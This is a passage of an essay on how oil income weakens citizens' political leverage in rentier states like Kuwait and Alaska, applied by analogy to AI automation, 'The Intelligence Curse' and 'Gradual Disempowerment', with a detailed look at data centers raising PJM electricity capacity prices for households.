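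The migrants have little leverage, even though the country depends on their work. They can't vote, their right to stay depends on an employer, and recruiters can easily find replacements abroad. In July 2008, thousands of Bangladeshi cleaners in Kuwait went on strike over low and unpaid wages. The government responded by setting a minimum wage for cleaners on public contracts, but it also deported hundreds of strikers.

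Neither migrants nor citizens fit a simple link between labor's share and power. Migrants produce much of the output outside the oil industry but have almost no political rights. Citizens produce little but receive a lot, and until 2024 they elected a parliament. Instead of bargaining power at work, they had citizenship, a legal claim on the state's income that depends on the state's willingness to honor it.

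### How oil income replaces taxes and consent

The rentier mechanism begins with government revenue. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $90 billion of it from taxes on people's work. If people work a tenth less because of a strike or an epidemic, the government loses $9 billion. If $90 billion came from oil instead and only $10 billion from taxes on work, the government would lose $1 billion. It would then have much less financial reason to care whether its citizens are productive or cooperative.

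Low taxes also change what citizens demand. Historians of England and France trace parliaments partly to kings who needed money and had to bargain for it. People who aren't taxed have less reason to ask how their ruler spends money. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) describes one of the few direct tests, a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia. Villagers exposed to taxation monitored their officials more closely, while those exposed to a windfall did not. The argument may not apply to the Middle East, where the political scientist John Waterbury, cited by Ross, found that heavy taxes had provoked revolts but no pressure for democracy.

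Oil states then use the money to win consent. They provide government jobs, cheap electricity, housing loans and free health care, and people who depend on these have something to lose by opposing the government. In January 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Kuwait's emir announced a gift of 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) to every citizen and free basic food for more than a year. But that November, protesters stormed the parliament building, and the prime minister resigned within two weeks.

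Spending can also keep independent groups from forming. Before oil, Kuwait's rulers relied on merchants for revenue, and the merchants expected a say in return. The political scientist Jill Crystal, whose work Ross draws on, found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to merchants. Kuwait's merchants are the clearest example in this case of absolute income and leverage moving in opposite directions, because they grew rich on government contracts and import licenses while their political influence shrank.

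Finally, oil can pay for soldiers and police. A government that taxes its people to pay for repression may provoke the unrest it wants to suppress, but one with oil income doesn't have this problem. It can also hire foreigners, as Bahrain does for its police, so it depends less on citizens' willingness to use force against each other. But money doesn't guarantee loyalty. Iran's monarchy spent much of the country's oil wealth on its armed forces and still fell in the revolution of 1979.

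### Whether oil really holds back democracy

To test the theory, Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 (least democratic) to 10 (most democratic) and examined whether fuel exports as a fraction of GDP predicted the score five years later. He controlled for the country's earlier score, its income per person, the share of its population that was Muslim, and whether it belonged to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

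An increase of one standard deviation in oil exports lowered the score by 0.49 points, and exports at Kuwait's level lowered it by about 1.5 points. The effect was much smaller in rich countries. Ross imagines a country of 20 million people that discovers an oil field worth $10 billion a year. The model predicts a loss of 0.93 points if income was $800 per person before the discovery, and 0.16 points if it was $8,000. This fits Norway and Britain, whose democracies seem not to have suffered from North Sea oil.

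Ross then tested parts of the mechanism. If low taxes explain why oil countries are less democratic, adding taxes to the model should shrink oil's effect. Adding taxes reduced the effect by 17 percent, adding government spending reduced it by 7 percent, and adding military spending reduced it by 6 percent. These changes are in the direction the theory predicts, but they leave most of oil's effect unexplained.

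Ross reported a more basic weakness of the study in a footnote. When he compared each country only with itself over time, oil no longer had a significant effect. Perhaps oil countries were undemocratic for older reasons, such as a history of tribal monarchy or colonial rule, and would have been undemocratic even without oil.

*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) disputes the claim that countries become less democratic as they rely more on resources. It uses data on resource income and democracy going back to 1800. Of 53 resource-reliant countries, only 8 showed a pattern that looked like a resource curse. In 19 others, democracy and resource income rose together, and 26 showed no clear pattern. A statistical model covering 163 countries from 1800 to 2006 also showed no curse. More oil income was, if anything, followed by slightly more democracy.

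Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data to argue that Haber and Menaldo had asked the wrong question, because oil's effect on democracy can't be judged from the oil states alone. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil became much more democratic.

They also argued that a 200-year average hides a change in who received the oil profits. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies controlled most of the oil trade and kept much of the profit. Then governments seized the companies' local assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of all oil profits rose from half in the early 1960s, before the expropriations, to 98 percent by 1974. If oil strengthens autocrats by providing government revenue, it should have done so only after this change.

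| | Yearly chance of becoming democratic: major oil producers | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.90% | 1.66% |
| 1981–2002 | 0.74% | 3.51% |

*Major producers earned more than $500 per person a year from oil and gas.*

In the earlier period, the difference is small enough to be due to chance. At the later period's rates, a country without much oil would have a 54 percent chance of becoming democratic within 22 years, compared with 15 percent for a major producer.

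Andersen and Ross reran Haber and Menaldo's model, letting oil's effect on democracy change around 1980, and found that it turned negative afterward. The size of the effect depends heavily on the year chosen for the change. In a related model, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if the change is dated to 1980, but by 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984. Andersen and Ross think nationalization caused the change but concede they can't prove it. The wave of democratization after 1980 was also strongest in eastern Europe and Latin America, where a common cause such as the Soviet collapse might explain part of the gap between oil states and other countries.

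Later work mostly supports them. In a 2015 review, Ross cites a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. Ross also observes that no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. Studies of countries that are already democratic conflict. Some find that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it endangers poor democracies with weak institutions.

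Latin America is the main exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports that dictatorships there were more likely to become democratic if they had oil. The political scientist Thad Dunning's explanation is that the wealthy elite in a very unequal country resists democracy because the poor would vote to tax it, and has less to fear if the government can pay for schools and pensions with oil money. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account of Britain, the poor wanted the vote to get redistribution. Dunning's theory adds that oil can fund redistribution without taking money from anyone.

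There is good evidence that oil income has helped autocratic governments stay in power since about 1980, but much weaker evidence that it destroys established democracies.

### Kuwait's suspended parliament

Kuwait had the strongest parliament in the Gulf. Its National Assembly, first elected in 1963, could reject laws and question ministers, and it often forced ministers out of office. The United Arab Emirates has similar wealth but only an advisory council, and the rulers appoint half its members. Gulf states with similar oil wealth could therefore have quite different political systems.

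The Assembly's powers were never secure. The Emir suspended it in 1976 and again in 1986. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the exiled rulers met leading citizens in Saudi Arabia that October and promised to restore the constitution. Kuwaitis elected a new Assembly in 1992. It returned partly because the exiled government had needed to show its foreign allies that Kuwaitis still wanted it back. That need gave citizens leverage that had nothing to do with wages or taxes.

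In May 2024 the Emir, Sheikh Mishal Al-Ahmad Al-Sabah, dissolved the Assembly again and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The Assembly had not returned by September 2026. That month, the country's highest appeal court overturned the acquittals of 15 defendants and sentenced several former members to prison, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Kuwait Court Orders Imprisonment of Former MPs, Including Musallam Al-Barrak* (2026). The charges included challenging the Emir's rights and authority. Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026) describes the case as part of a continuing campaign against the Assembly's members.

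The government has also narrowed the group of people with political rights. In August 2026 the cabinet approved changes that would remove naturalized citizens' political rights and expand the grounds for revoking citizenship, according to The National's *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights* (2026). Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026) reports that the change then became law by decree. The withdrawal of citizenship has affected thousands of people, according to Euronews' *الكويت تشدد قانون الجنسية* (2026). For them the risk is economic as well as political, because citizenship entitles a person to a government job, a subsidized house and the other benefits of oil.

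Most Kuwaitis kept their salaries and benefits when they lost their parliament in May 2024, so the change was hardly visible in household incomes. But citizens no longer have their main means of objecting if the government later decides to cut those incomes.

### Alaska's halved dividend

Alaskans still had the vote when they lost half of a yearly oil dividend. In 1976 they amended the state constitution to put part of Alaska's oil revenue into a permanent fund. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. Alaska has no personal income tax or statewide sales tax.

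Under a formula in state law, the dividend for 2016 would have been a little over $2,000. Oil prices had collapsed and the state had a large deficit, so Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money, and each person received $1,022. A family of four lost about $4,000. A state senator and two former legislators sued. In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the formula didn't entitle anyone to a payment. The legislature has to approve the money every year, as it does for schools or roads, and the governor can veto it.

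Politicians have fought over the dividend every year since. In 2018, Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to pay the full amount set by the formula and make up for past cuts, but the legislature still paid much less. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as in 1982, when a dollar bought more than three times as much.

Alaskans weren't powerless, and some voters preferred the cuts, which helped pay for public services and allowed the state to avoid an income tax. The fund survived because the constitution protects its principal, but the dividend has no such protection, and Alaskans own no shares in the fund that they could vote or defend in court as property. The case supports Trammell and Ho's preference for giving people shares over paying them an income. If one veto can halve a popular cash payment in a democracy, a payment from a government that doesn't face elections is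 even less secure.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies the rentier mechanism to AI. It argues that if AI does the work, governments and companies no longer get a return from educating people and keeping them healthy, and the institutions that own or tax AI can prosper while the population gets poorer. An earlier post by Drago with the same title predicts that powerful actors will face "rentier state-like incentives with far higher stakes" and so will stop investing in people, who won't be able to support themselves.

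The series includes a revised version of Laine's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) discusses a similar danger, that AGI could concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions, but treats it as a tail risk (unlikely but very bad).

The Gulf states contradict the bleakest part of Drago's prediction. Their rulers hardly need citizens' work, yet they pay for schools, hospitals and comfortable public jobs. They do so partly because they can easily afford it, with large oil incomes and few citizens. They may also want loyalty, legitimacy or political calm, none of which depends on economic output. But other oil states have been less generous. Equatorial Guinea's output per person approached that of some European countries at the height of its oil boom, while most of its people remained poor. Rulers who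 don't need their people can treat them well or badly, and the incentive that Drago and Laine describe removes only one reason for treating them well.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Norway is the obvious reason for hope, because its voters, courts and unions were already strong enough to decide what happened to the oil money when it arrived. It adopted a constitution in 1814 and parliamentary government in 1884, and oil companies did not make the first big discovery in its waters until 1969. Many of the countries leading in AI are also democracies, so Norway may be a better guide to their future than Kuwait. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for their histories to prove that good institutions prevent the curse. Comparing any two countries has this problem, but the finding that oil does less harm in rich countries comes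 from a comparison of more than a hundred countries.

A more serious limit is that Norway has always depended on its people's work. Fuel exports were only 13 percent of its GDP in 1995, and even today taxes pay for most public spending. Norwegian workers can still bring the country to a halt. Norway's experience shows that a democracy can survive a large windfall, but not whether one would survive if its citizens' work became worthless.

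Even the purest rentier states have needed some human labor. In late 1978, striking workers cut Iran's oil output from about 6 million barrels a day to 1.5 million or less, depriving the Shah of most export revenue in the last months before the monarchy fell. In April 2016, Kuwaiti oil workers struck over planned pay changes, and output fell by more than half. They went back after three days without an agreement, but a few thousand people had been able to threaten the income of the whole state. Rulers have also needed soldiers willing to fire on a crowd. Full automation would remove both constraints on rulers, so in this respect the intelligence curse would be worse than the resource curse.

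Who receives the money may matter as much as the amount. Oil seems to have begun protecting autocrats only when governments took the profits from private companies. In several former Soviet countries, according to research that Ross reviews, oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. Most AI computing capacity now belongs to a few private companies. A government that taxed them would gain revenue that didn't depend on ordinary workers, but the government would rely on the companies, which could demand influence in return. Dunning's explanation for Latin America, that oil reassured the rich by letting governments spend money without taxing private fortunes, wouldn't apply well to AI, because the profits from AI would themselves be the largest private fortunes.

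AI also differs from an oil field in that its owners have to keep investing to earn anything, because rivals keep building better or cheaper systems. If competition drives prices down, much of the gain goes to customers, and the owners may not collect large rents. This weakens the comparison with a state that owns all the oil in its territory. But competition between AI companies wouldn't make anyone need workers again, so it would protect people's purchasing power better than their bargaining power.

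Oil states also sell to an outside world. Kuwait's rulers don't need Kuwaitis as customers, but their revenue still depends on human prosperity somewhere, because people in other countries drive the cars and buy the goods that oil helps to make. If every country automated, there would be no outside economy built on human work and spending. The owners of machines could sell mainly to each other, buying power plants, chips and robots to build more machines, and people's spending would matter only to the extent that they received a share of the income. The outside world has also limited what happens inside oil states. Foreign armies drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, and migrants can leave for better jobs elsewhere. People in a fully automated world could turn to other countries for such help only if some of those countries still answered to their citizens.

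## Data centers and households competing for electricity

If the owners of machines did nearly all the spending, they could outbid everyone else for things that are hard to make more of. Other people might then lose something they need even while their incomes rose. For this reason, Restrepo's guarantee about total wages has an exception for scarce land and energy. In parts of the United States, households already compete with data centers for electricity.

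### When three times the income buys a tenth as much

Suppose output, measured in ordinary goods such as clothes and cars, grows thirtyfold while the human share of spending falls from 70 to 7 percent. If total spending starts at 100, people's spending rises from 70 to 210 (7 percent of 3,000), so their income in ordinary goods triples.

Suppose the supply of a resource, such as land near a city, can't grow, and everyone spends the same fraction of income on it, including companies and any AI systems with their own budgets. People's share of the resource then equals their share of total spending, so it falls from 70 to 7 percent. Total spending on the resource rises thirtyfold while its quantity stays the same, so the price also rises thirtyfold. People have three times the income but can buy only a tenth as much of the resource as before.

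The effect on overall living standards depends on how much of people's budget goes to the resource. If that fraction is always *s*, the usual way to combine the two changes is to weight them by their places in the budget:

change in living standards = 3^(1−*s*) × 0.1^*s*

If people spend a fifth of their budgets on the resource, living standards rise to about 1.5 times their earlier level (2.41 × 0.63). If they spend half, living standards fall by almost half (1.73 × 0.32 = 0.55). Living standards stay the same at a budget share of about 32 percent. If the human share had stayed at 70 percent, people would have had thirty times as many ordinary goods and just as much of the resource as before. A fall in the human share can therefore make people poorer in absolute terms.

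The result is much better if supply can grow:

| Supply of the resource | Amount people get | Living standards if it takes a fifth of budgets | Living standards if it takes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | −90% | ×1.5 | ×0.55 |
| Triples | −70% | ×1.9 | ×0.95 |
| Grows tenfold | Unchanged | ×2.4 | ×1.7 |
| Grows thirtyfold | Triples | ×3 | ×3 |

Supply of the resource has to grow tenfold for people to keep as much of it as they had. But even when people spend half their budgets on it, their living standards stop falling once supply has grown about 3.3-fold.

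Assuming that everyone spends a constant fraction of income on a resource understates the harm when the resource is a necessity, because people can't easily cut back on it. If the price rises thirtyfold while income triples, a household that used to spend 10 percent of its income on the resource would need its whole income to buy the same amount.

### Capacity prices in PJM

The supply of electricity can grow, but only slowly, because power plants take years to build. PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 67 million people in the District of Columbia and all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois. Its customers pay for electricity and for capacity, which is a power plant's commitment to be available when demand peaks. PJM buys capacity in auctions, and every winning plant gets the same price. When supply is tight, a small increase in demand can therefore raise the price of all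 the capacity PJM buys.

Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, give the prices:

| Delivery year (June to May) | Price per megawatt per day | Part of total cost due to data centers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | No estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 64% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (price cap) | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (price cap) | 40% |
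| 2028/29 | $325.00 (price cap) | 38% |

A 500-megawatt plant earned about $5 million in 2024/25 for being available and will earn about $59 million in 2028/29. PJM (2026) announced the 2028/29 price on July 14 and scheduled the next auction for December.

The percentages come from Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets. It estimates what each auction would have cost without data centers and other large new users. The middle three figures in the table are calculated from the increases it reports. According to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026), the monitor attributes to data centers $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost and $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, of the total cost of the last four auctions.

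Very little of that money bought additional capacity. In the auction for 2026/27, the large new users raised total payments by 82 percent but capacity by only 0.7 percent. Over a year or two, PJM's capacity is therefore almost fixed, like the resource in the example.

The percentages in the table decline because the price cap held down the total, not because data centers' effect was fading. The monitor's estimates imply that, without the cap, large new users would have accounted for about 74 percent of the cost for 2027/28.

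High prices have so far attracted few new power plants. In the latest auction, new plants and upgrades to existing ones supplied only 525 of the 138,318 megawatts that PJM bought. Power Magazine's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard* reports that the auction fell about 6,800 megawatts short of PJM's reliability requirement, the second shortfall in a row. Lahvis and colleagues blame permits, scarce equipment and a slow connection process, which took an average of 7.4 years for new gas plants in one study. Investors also hesitate to finance new plants because PJM guarantees the price for only one year and nobody knows how many of the planned data centers will be built. Most of the extra revenue from high prices has gone to the owners of existing plants.

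### What households pay

New Jersey's average electricity bills rose 17 to 20 percent in 2025. Capacity charges rose from 6.5 percent of PJM's wholesale power costs in 2024 to 15.8 percent in 2025. With other costs unchanged, that increase would have raised wholesale costs by 11 percent. Because wholesale power is only part of a household's bill, capacity prices probably explain less than half of New Jersey's increase.

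The $6.3 billion comes to about $94 for the year for each person PJM serves. Households will pay less than that directly, because businesses, including the data centers, share the cost. Some utilities also own plants or have long-term contracts that protect them from the auction price. But the $6.3 billion covers only capacity, and Joseph Bowring, the monitoring company's president, says data centers have also made energy and transmission more expensive.

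Not everyone agrees that data centers are the main cause. Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, a report funded by the Data Center Coalition, attribute about half of the first big price jump to growing demand, mostly from data centers, and the other half to plant retirements and changes in the auction rules. These views conflict less than they seem to, because several causes can each account for more than half of the jump. When supply is barely sufficient, removing any one of them might have prevented most of it.

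Beer and colleagues also found no evidence that other customers have subsidized data centers by covering part of the cost of serving them. That may well be right, but a data center that pays its full cost still raises its neighbors' electricity prices if supply is short, just as a rich buyer who pays full price for a beach house makes the next one more expensive.

Households in PJM mostly use as much electricity as before and pay more for it, because their demand hardly responds to price. A typical estimate is that a 10 percent price increase reduces use by 1 percent in the short run. Families therefore have less money to spend on other things.

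### How new demand can lower rates

Much of what a utility spends doesn't depend on how much electricity it sells. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year, sells a billion kilowatt-hours and pays 5 cents for the fuel to produce each one. It has to charge 15 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover its costs. A data center then increases sales by a quarter. If connecting it adds $10 million a year to fixed costs, the rate can fall to 13.8 cents. If serving it requires new plants and power lines that cost $50 million a year, the rate has to rise to 17 cents.

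Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, find that until recently, data center growth usually lowered residential electricity rates. They estimate that a 10 percent increase in a state's data center capacity lowered these rates by about 0.4 percent. By that estimate, data center growth between 2019 and 2024 would have reduced the average customer's rate by 6 percent.

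Comparing states directly could mislead, because companies may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore predict where data centers went from the length of interstate highways planned in each state in 1947. They argue that, after accounting for population and GDP, this length is related to electricity prices only through data centers. But highways also attracted factories and warehouses, whose demand could have lowered rates in the same way. The highway plan predicts data center growth only weakly, so the 6 percent estimate is uncertain. Still, a test designed for weak predictors rejects the hypothesis that data centers raised rates, and rate increases were about average in Virginia, where data centers use more than 20 percent of the electricity.

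Their data end in 2024, before the first high capacity price took effect in June 2025, and they warn that supply constraints could reverse the result. Rivera Rivota, Weigelt, Guevara and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a review supported by Google's philanthropic arm, report that national residential prices roughly tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024 and rose more than twice as fast in 2025. They also blame storms, wildfires, fuel prices and aging equipment, so the national figures are weaker evidence that data centers raise prices than PJM's auctions are.

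In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) use a model of Texas to examine 371 announced data center projects that would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In a representative case, serving them raises residential costs by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $200 a year for a household that uses 12,000 kilowatt-hours. If companies can build new gas plants near the data centers, the increase falls by nearly half, to 0.92 cents, or about $110 a year.

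### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

A household outbid for electricity by a data center today is mostly competing with other people, because human shareholders own data centers and people use their services. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, considers what happens if that stops being true.

The paper's economic argument starts from the observation that markets serve whoever spends and invests. Companies make things people want because people have money, and people have money largely because companies need their work. AI weakens this connection as it takes over jobs and then management. A company that kept people in charge of decisions machines could make faster and more cheaply would lose business to its rivals, so the change can happen even if nobody wants it. As the human share of income falls, a growing share of spending and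 investment follows the goals of companies and AI systems rather than those of households. Total output can keep growing while less and less of it serves human needs.

In the thirtyfold example, people's spending rises from 70 to 210, and all other spending rises from 30 to 2,790. People account for less than 5 percent of the new sales, so a company looking for growth would have little reason to consider them.

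Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of power, in which people grow richer but no longer influence where the economy is going, from an absolute one, in which they can't afford what they need. They expect people to lose power in politics and culture too, as machines replace those whose participation keeps institutions responsive. Losses in one area would make losses in the others harder to resist. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could lobby for rules that favored machines, and a state that taxed those companies would have less reason to refuse.

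One reply is that a small share of an enormous economy can still be a large market. In the example, makers of shoes or medicines for people would have three times the sales, and they wouldn't be hurt by companies and AI systems spending about 13 times as much as people. This reply works for goods that producers can make more of, but it fails where both markets need the same scarce input. A medicine with three times the sales might still not be worth developing if the computing time needed to discover it cost thirty times as much.

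The second reply is that people may own the machines, so AI systems that invest on their owners' behalf would still be working for people. But an owner who lets AI reinvest all the profits forever has a claim on the economy without much influence over it. The strength of the reply depends on whether owners would notice and object. Loyal AI advisers could warn them, which is probably the best reason to think people wouldn't gradually lose power by accident. Warnings wouldn't remove the competition, though, because each company and country might still fear falling behind if it held back alone.

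People could also use government to keep the human share high through redistribution, or to reserve some of a scarce resource for households through regulation. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to get harder as governments come to need people less as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. In 2026, American governments still needed people in all these roles, and they restrained the electricity market.

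### Votes against spending power

PJM's price cap grew out of an agreement with Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania. The market monitor estimates that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion in its first two auctions, Utility Dive reports. Without the cap, the latest price would have been $554.72 instead of $325, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*. PJM has since agreed to keep a cap through 2029/30.

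The cap limits what households pay, but it doesn't create electricity. If there isn't enough for everyone, somebody has to decide who goes without. PJM has proposed that new data centers either bring their own supply or accept interruptions when the grid is short. Under that rule, households would keep their power because regulators put them first, even if data centers were willing to pay more. The rule might also be cheaper for everyone. Lahvis and colleagues cite a study by Yury Dvorkin and Abraham Silverman that found PJM's system-wide costs would be $15 billion to $16 billion a year lower if data centers accepted interruptions.

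In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers. Bowring says the companies can't keep that pledge under PJM's current rules, because everyone buys capacity in the same auction. He wants data centers to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction.

CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers on November 3, 2026. Voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, even though it had far more money than any of the towns involved. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

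Its money had less influence here because the decision was about land use, which American law leaves largely to local governments, and because residents made it by voting. The results are not a random sample of American opinion, since such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. But opposition seems widespread, as about 70 percent of Americans tell pollsters they don't want a data center near them.

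A town can't avoid higher electricity prices by banning data centers. PJM's latest capacity price was the same throughout its territory, so a New Jersey town that bans them still pays more because of those in Virginia. Developers can also look for another town. Local votes would limit total construction only if they became common enough to make good sites scarce, which is possible. In July, the credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned that growing opposition could make data center projects riskier to finance, and developers had already canceled some large ones.

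Residents can also vote down a data center more easily than they can secure a share of its earnings. They have won once the developer gives up, but a share would require a tax that survives every later election and budget. In Alaska, a single veto halved residents' dividend. The November votes are therefore better evidence that people can stop a project they dislike than that they could live on the income from machines.

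The votes also took place while the country still depended on human work. Most federal revenue came from taxes on people's incomes and wages, and the officials, police and judges who would enforce the results were residents who paid electricity bills too. Voters would find it much harder to overrule an industry that supplied most of a government's revenue and the machines to do its work.
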